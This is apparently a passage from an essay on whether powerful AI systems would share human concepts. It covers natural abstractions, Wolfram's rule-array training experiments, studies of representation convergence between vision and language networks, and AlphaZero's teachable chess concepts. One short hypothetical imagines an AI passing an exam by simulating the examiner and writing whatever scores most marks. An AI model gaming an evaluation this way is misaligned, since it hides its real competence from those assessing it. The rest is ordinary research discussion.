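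Wolfram describes how different those directions might be. An animal that relied on smell would describe the world by how odours drift and spread, and the odours might vary in several hundred dimensions, compared with three for human colour vision. A mind that mainly sensed moving fluids might have little use even for the concept of an object. A brain a million times faster than a human one would register individual photons, but it might still combine them into something like an ordinary scene.

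He thinks today's neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no name in any human language. He sees image generators as further evidence, because the vast majority of the pictures they could produce lie between the things people have words for, where people could have concepts but don't yet.

This could still be consistent with Wentworth's discrete set, since a set can be both discrete and infinite, as the whole numbers are. Wentworth could also reply that most of the gaps between named concepts are empty because a concept there would predict nothing. The views differ on how much two capable minds would have in common. Wentworth holds that a fully general mind has to be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions, learning some as needed. If the network is infinite, no finite mind can learn more than a small part of it, and two equally capable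 minds might learn different parts.

Wolfram expects that two brains with different basic concepts, such as different sets of basic colours, could translate between those concepts if they lived in similar environments. A much bigger brain could probably give people a simplified account of what it was thinking, but they might miss most of the detail, like a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

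### Alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects more divergence than either of them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth quotes him calling AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In the same passage, Yudkowsky doubts that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would translate into human thoughts even if people could see past the numbers that encode them.

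In a comment under Wentworth's post, he says he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because he expects AIs and humans to agree somewhat on concepts that only serve to predict the natural world. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them.

Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". How easy something is depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI that has nothing like effort might not have the concept. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective too, so he expects an AI's concepts to match them poorly. He allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough to have some counterpart in an AI.

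Wentworth gave about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about natural abstractions. In a later reply, he agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally the way a human does. But it might still need the concept to predict people, as a doctor who has never been in labour needs the concept of a contraction.

Another participant in the discussion argues that powerful minds will agree with each other, but not with humans, about which concepts to use. People's predictions contain some error because of the concepts they use. A mind that wants much more accurate predictions has to describe the world differently, and all the descriptions that are accurate enough may be very unlike the human one. The history of science gives this argument some support. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and their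 successors dropped the concept because it didn't fit careful measurements. But chemists still use the concepts of fire, ash and metal, which are good enough for many everyday predictions.

A mind might even pass an exam without using human concepts. In an example from the same discussion, an AI simulates the examiner in full physical detail, as the Martians did with Wall Street, and writes whatever earns the most marks. Given any realistic amount of computing power, the AI would do better if it had some concept of what the questions mean.

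### Machinery that happens to work

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that a capable reasoner has concepts of some kind. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Wolfram suggests that a trained system may instead work without any mechanism a person could explain.

Wolfram studied rule arrays, which are simple enough to draw. A rule array is like a cellular automaton, except that each cell at each step can follow a different rule from a short list. He trained these arrays by random mutation, repeatedly changing the rule at one place and keeping the change if the result was no worse.

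In one experiment, the list contained Rules 4 and 146, and the goal was a pattern that grew from one black cell and died out after exactly 50 steps. Under Rule 4 a lone black cell stays black, while under Rule 146 it turns white. A simple solution is to use Rule 4 everywhere except at the black cell's position at the right step, where the array uses Rule 146. The cell then turns white, and its neighbours stay white because they follow Rule 4.

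Instead of this solution, random mutation usually finds a complicated pattern that happens to last 50 steps, and different runs find different patterns. Another array learned to approximate a simple mathematical function after 50,000 mutations, again with no mechanism that Wolfram could identify.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around. The wall may stand, but the only explanation for its pattern is that those stones were available. He thinks that requiring a system to be understandable would be like insisting on bricks of a standard shape, and would exclude most of the computations that make machine learning successful.

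His one exception is that people may find regularities in trained systems, because these have pockets of reducibility like any other irreducible process. For example, a large network's error often falls along a smooth curve during training. But a regularity like this needn't explain how the network arrives at its answers.

The experiments are weak evidence about large networks. Random mutation is much cruder than the usual training method, which adjusts all of a network's weights together in the direction that reduces its error. Wolfram also trained an ordinary small network, with about 100 adjustable numbers, and its internal values looked complicated too. But a network can contain a mechanism that is hard to see in a picture. The networks that Gray trained on Rule 150 would also look like a mass of numbers, but Gray showed that two of them computed XOR.

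Wentworth accepts that good performance doesn't require recognisable concepts. A system could behave optimally even if it encrypted everything it senses, did all its reasoning on what looks like noise, and decrypted the result. He expects natural abstractions to appear because training favours solutions that keep working when the data or the system's internal settings change a little. Researchers can investigate whether this effect is strong enough to produce them by comparing trained networks.

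### Do different networks agree?

A neural network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers. Items with similar lists are neighbours, and researchers can check whether two networks give each item the same neighbours.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared model of reality. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, giving the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. For each item i, let A_i be its k nearest neighbours according to the vision network, and B_i its k nearest according to the language model. The score is the average over all items of

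|A_i ∩ B_i| / k,

which is the fraction of neighbours that the two networks have in common. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and found that more capable language models agreed better with vision networks.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger collections. Among 1,024 items, one vision network and one language model scored 0.135, meaning they shared on average 1.35 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008, or less than a tenth of a neighbour. That is still far above chance, which falls even faster as the collection grows, but the two networks rarely shared any close neighbours.

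A vision network and a language model agree more easily on small collections because there are fewer choices. If only a few pictures show cars, both networks will group them together. In a large collection, the vision network may group cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model groups captions about the same model of car. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data didn't show this drop in agreement.

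When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at one per cent of the collection as it grew, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the improvement from stronger language models levels off among recent ones.

Another problem is that measures comparing the whole arrangement of items at once tend to give larger networks higher scores, even when the networks have nothing in common (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). With only 1,024 items and thousands of numbers for each, even unrelated sets of numbers look somewhat alike. Networks with more layers also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best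 match.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, then recalculated the best score many times. If τ is the level that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and s is the real score on a scale that ends at 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a real score of 0.30 with τ at 0.25 becomes about 0.07.

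They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It lowered the correlation between one measure of the whole arrangement and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks become more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are still a coarse test, so the result may only reflect the same agreement about broad categories.

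*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that agreement on how items relate to each other extends beyond close neighbours to the whole arrangement. But it too reports much weaker convergence when the comparison requires numerical distances to match more closely.

Even the agreement on broad categories may come from people rather than from the world. People wrote the captions and took the photographs, mostly of things that interested them, with cameras designed for the light that human eyes can see. Two networks might both learn the category "car" because humans photograph cars and write about them, even if a mind with other interests would never use it. Satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also chose what those instruments would measure.

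A better test would be to compare networks trained on data that depend less on human categories, such as simulated protein motions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely studied convergence in networks that predict how actions change a world. Such networks are more relevant to the question of simulation than networks that only represent captions and pictures. The latter have nothing to simulate, so giving them more compute can't show whether simulation would replace their categories.

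### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It examines tens of thousands of positions a second, far more than any person can. Its concepts are therefore better evidence about which concepts a powerful reasoner would use if it hadn't learned from human data.

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that many human chess concepts, such as the balance of material, can be read from AlphaZero's internal numbers. A year later, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lacked. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers and searched for directions that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse ones. They discarded directions that were too close to what human games contained, and any that another network couldn't learn from example positions.

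Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four did better on new ones than they had at first. They had learned from examples, without verbal definitions of the concepts.

This supports the idea that a stronger reasoner would have many human concepts and some new ones that people could learn. But the study involved only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. AlphaZero and the grandmasters also had the same board, pieces and goal, so they had more in common than two arbitrary minds would. And because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, their results can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts a person could learn.
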